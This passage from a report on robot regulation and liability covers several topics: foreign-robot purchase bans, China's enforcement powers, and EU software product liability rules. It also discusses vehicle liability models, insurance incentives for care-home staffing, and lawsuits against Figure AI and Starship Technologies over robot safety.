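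Morrison Foerster also warns that even small changes to an approved model may need a new authorisation, which the ban could block. A foreign maker might therefore be unable to add a better safety sensor. In the same month, the House of Representatives passed a defence bill with a measure that would restrict only the Pentagon's purchases of humanoids from foreign adversaries, as Cleary Gottlieb's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Robotics, Power Inverters to Covered List* (2026) reports.

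In China, the Product Quality Law lets authorities stop the sale of goods that fail mandatory health and safety standards, confiscate them and impose fines of up to three times their value. This could become a powerful way to enforce limits on humanoids, but the mandatory standard on their ethical design is still only planned. Inspectors cannot enforce a force limit or a requirement for a person's approval until a standard includes one. Manufacturers and sellers pay the fines, so the fines would not stop a care home from cutting its staff.

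### Who pays for an injury

Liability law can apply even where no regulator has set a limit, because an injured person may be able to show that a robot was defective or that someone used it carelessly. From 9 December 2026, new EU product liability rules will cover software as well as hardware in newly marketed products. A manufacturer can then be liable for a defect that its update introduces. Anyone else who substantially modifies the robot outside the manufacturer's control can become liable for the modified product. If the injury happened because the care home sent the carer elsewhere, the resident would usually have to rely on national negligence law.

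Road law offers simpler arrangements. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes an authorised company stand in for the driver while a car drives itself. In Germany, the "keeper" of a highly automated car, a person or company whose role is much like an owner's, is strictly liable for injuries. Perlo and colleagues object that holding the keeper liable ignores the maker, the software updater and the operator. This is a fair point about blame, but a resident with a broken arm benefits from having one obvious party to claim against. The care home could then try to recover the money from whoever caused the fault.

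Insurance could also give employers a reason to keep enough staff. An insurer might charge less if the robot's log shows a carer present at every lift, and the insurer could check the log every month, far more often than a public inspector is likely to visit. If the home breaks the staffing condition, the policy should still pay the resident, and the insurer should recover the money from the home. Otherwise the employer's decision would leave the resident both injured and uncompensated.

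No regulator appears to have fined a robot maker in 2025 or 2026 for exceeding a limit on contact force. The most prominent lawsuit about robot strength is an employment case. Figure AI's former head of product safety, Robert Gruendel, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025 (Ngo, *Engineer says he was fired*, 2025). He says he warned executives that the company's humanoids were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. He claims the company dismissed him in September, days after his "most direct and documented safety complaints" (Newsio, *Figure AI sued by whistleblower*, 2025).

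Gruendel also alleges that executives "gutted" a safety plan he had provided before a funding round. Figure denies wrongdoing and says it dismissed him for poor performance, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). No ruling has been reported. The case is about why he lost his job, so the court may never have to decide how hard the robots can hit. Still, a safety engineer may know about a dangerous design long before the robot reaches a customer. Inspections would miss this evidence, so legal protection for whistleblowers can help enforce a force limit.

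In another lawsuit, a woman in Tempe, Arizona, is suing Starship Technologies over a food delivery robot that she says knocked her down and struck her repeatedly in autumn 2023, while she was working as a parking attendant at a university garage (KYMA, *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries*, 2026). A cyclist in New Jersey also plans to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company after a robot allegedly hit him (Cortright, *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company*, 2026).

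If the robot did hit her more than once, a court would want to know what its sensors detected after the first impact and whether anyone was monitoring it. News of her lawsuit came more than two and a half years after the alleged incident. Under a rule like the EU's, which requires records of a machine's safety decisions to be kept for only one year, that evidence could be gone unless someone had saved it. A better rule would require the company to preserve the full record as soon as anyone reports an injury and keep it until the deadline for a lawsuit has passed.
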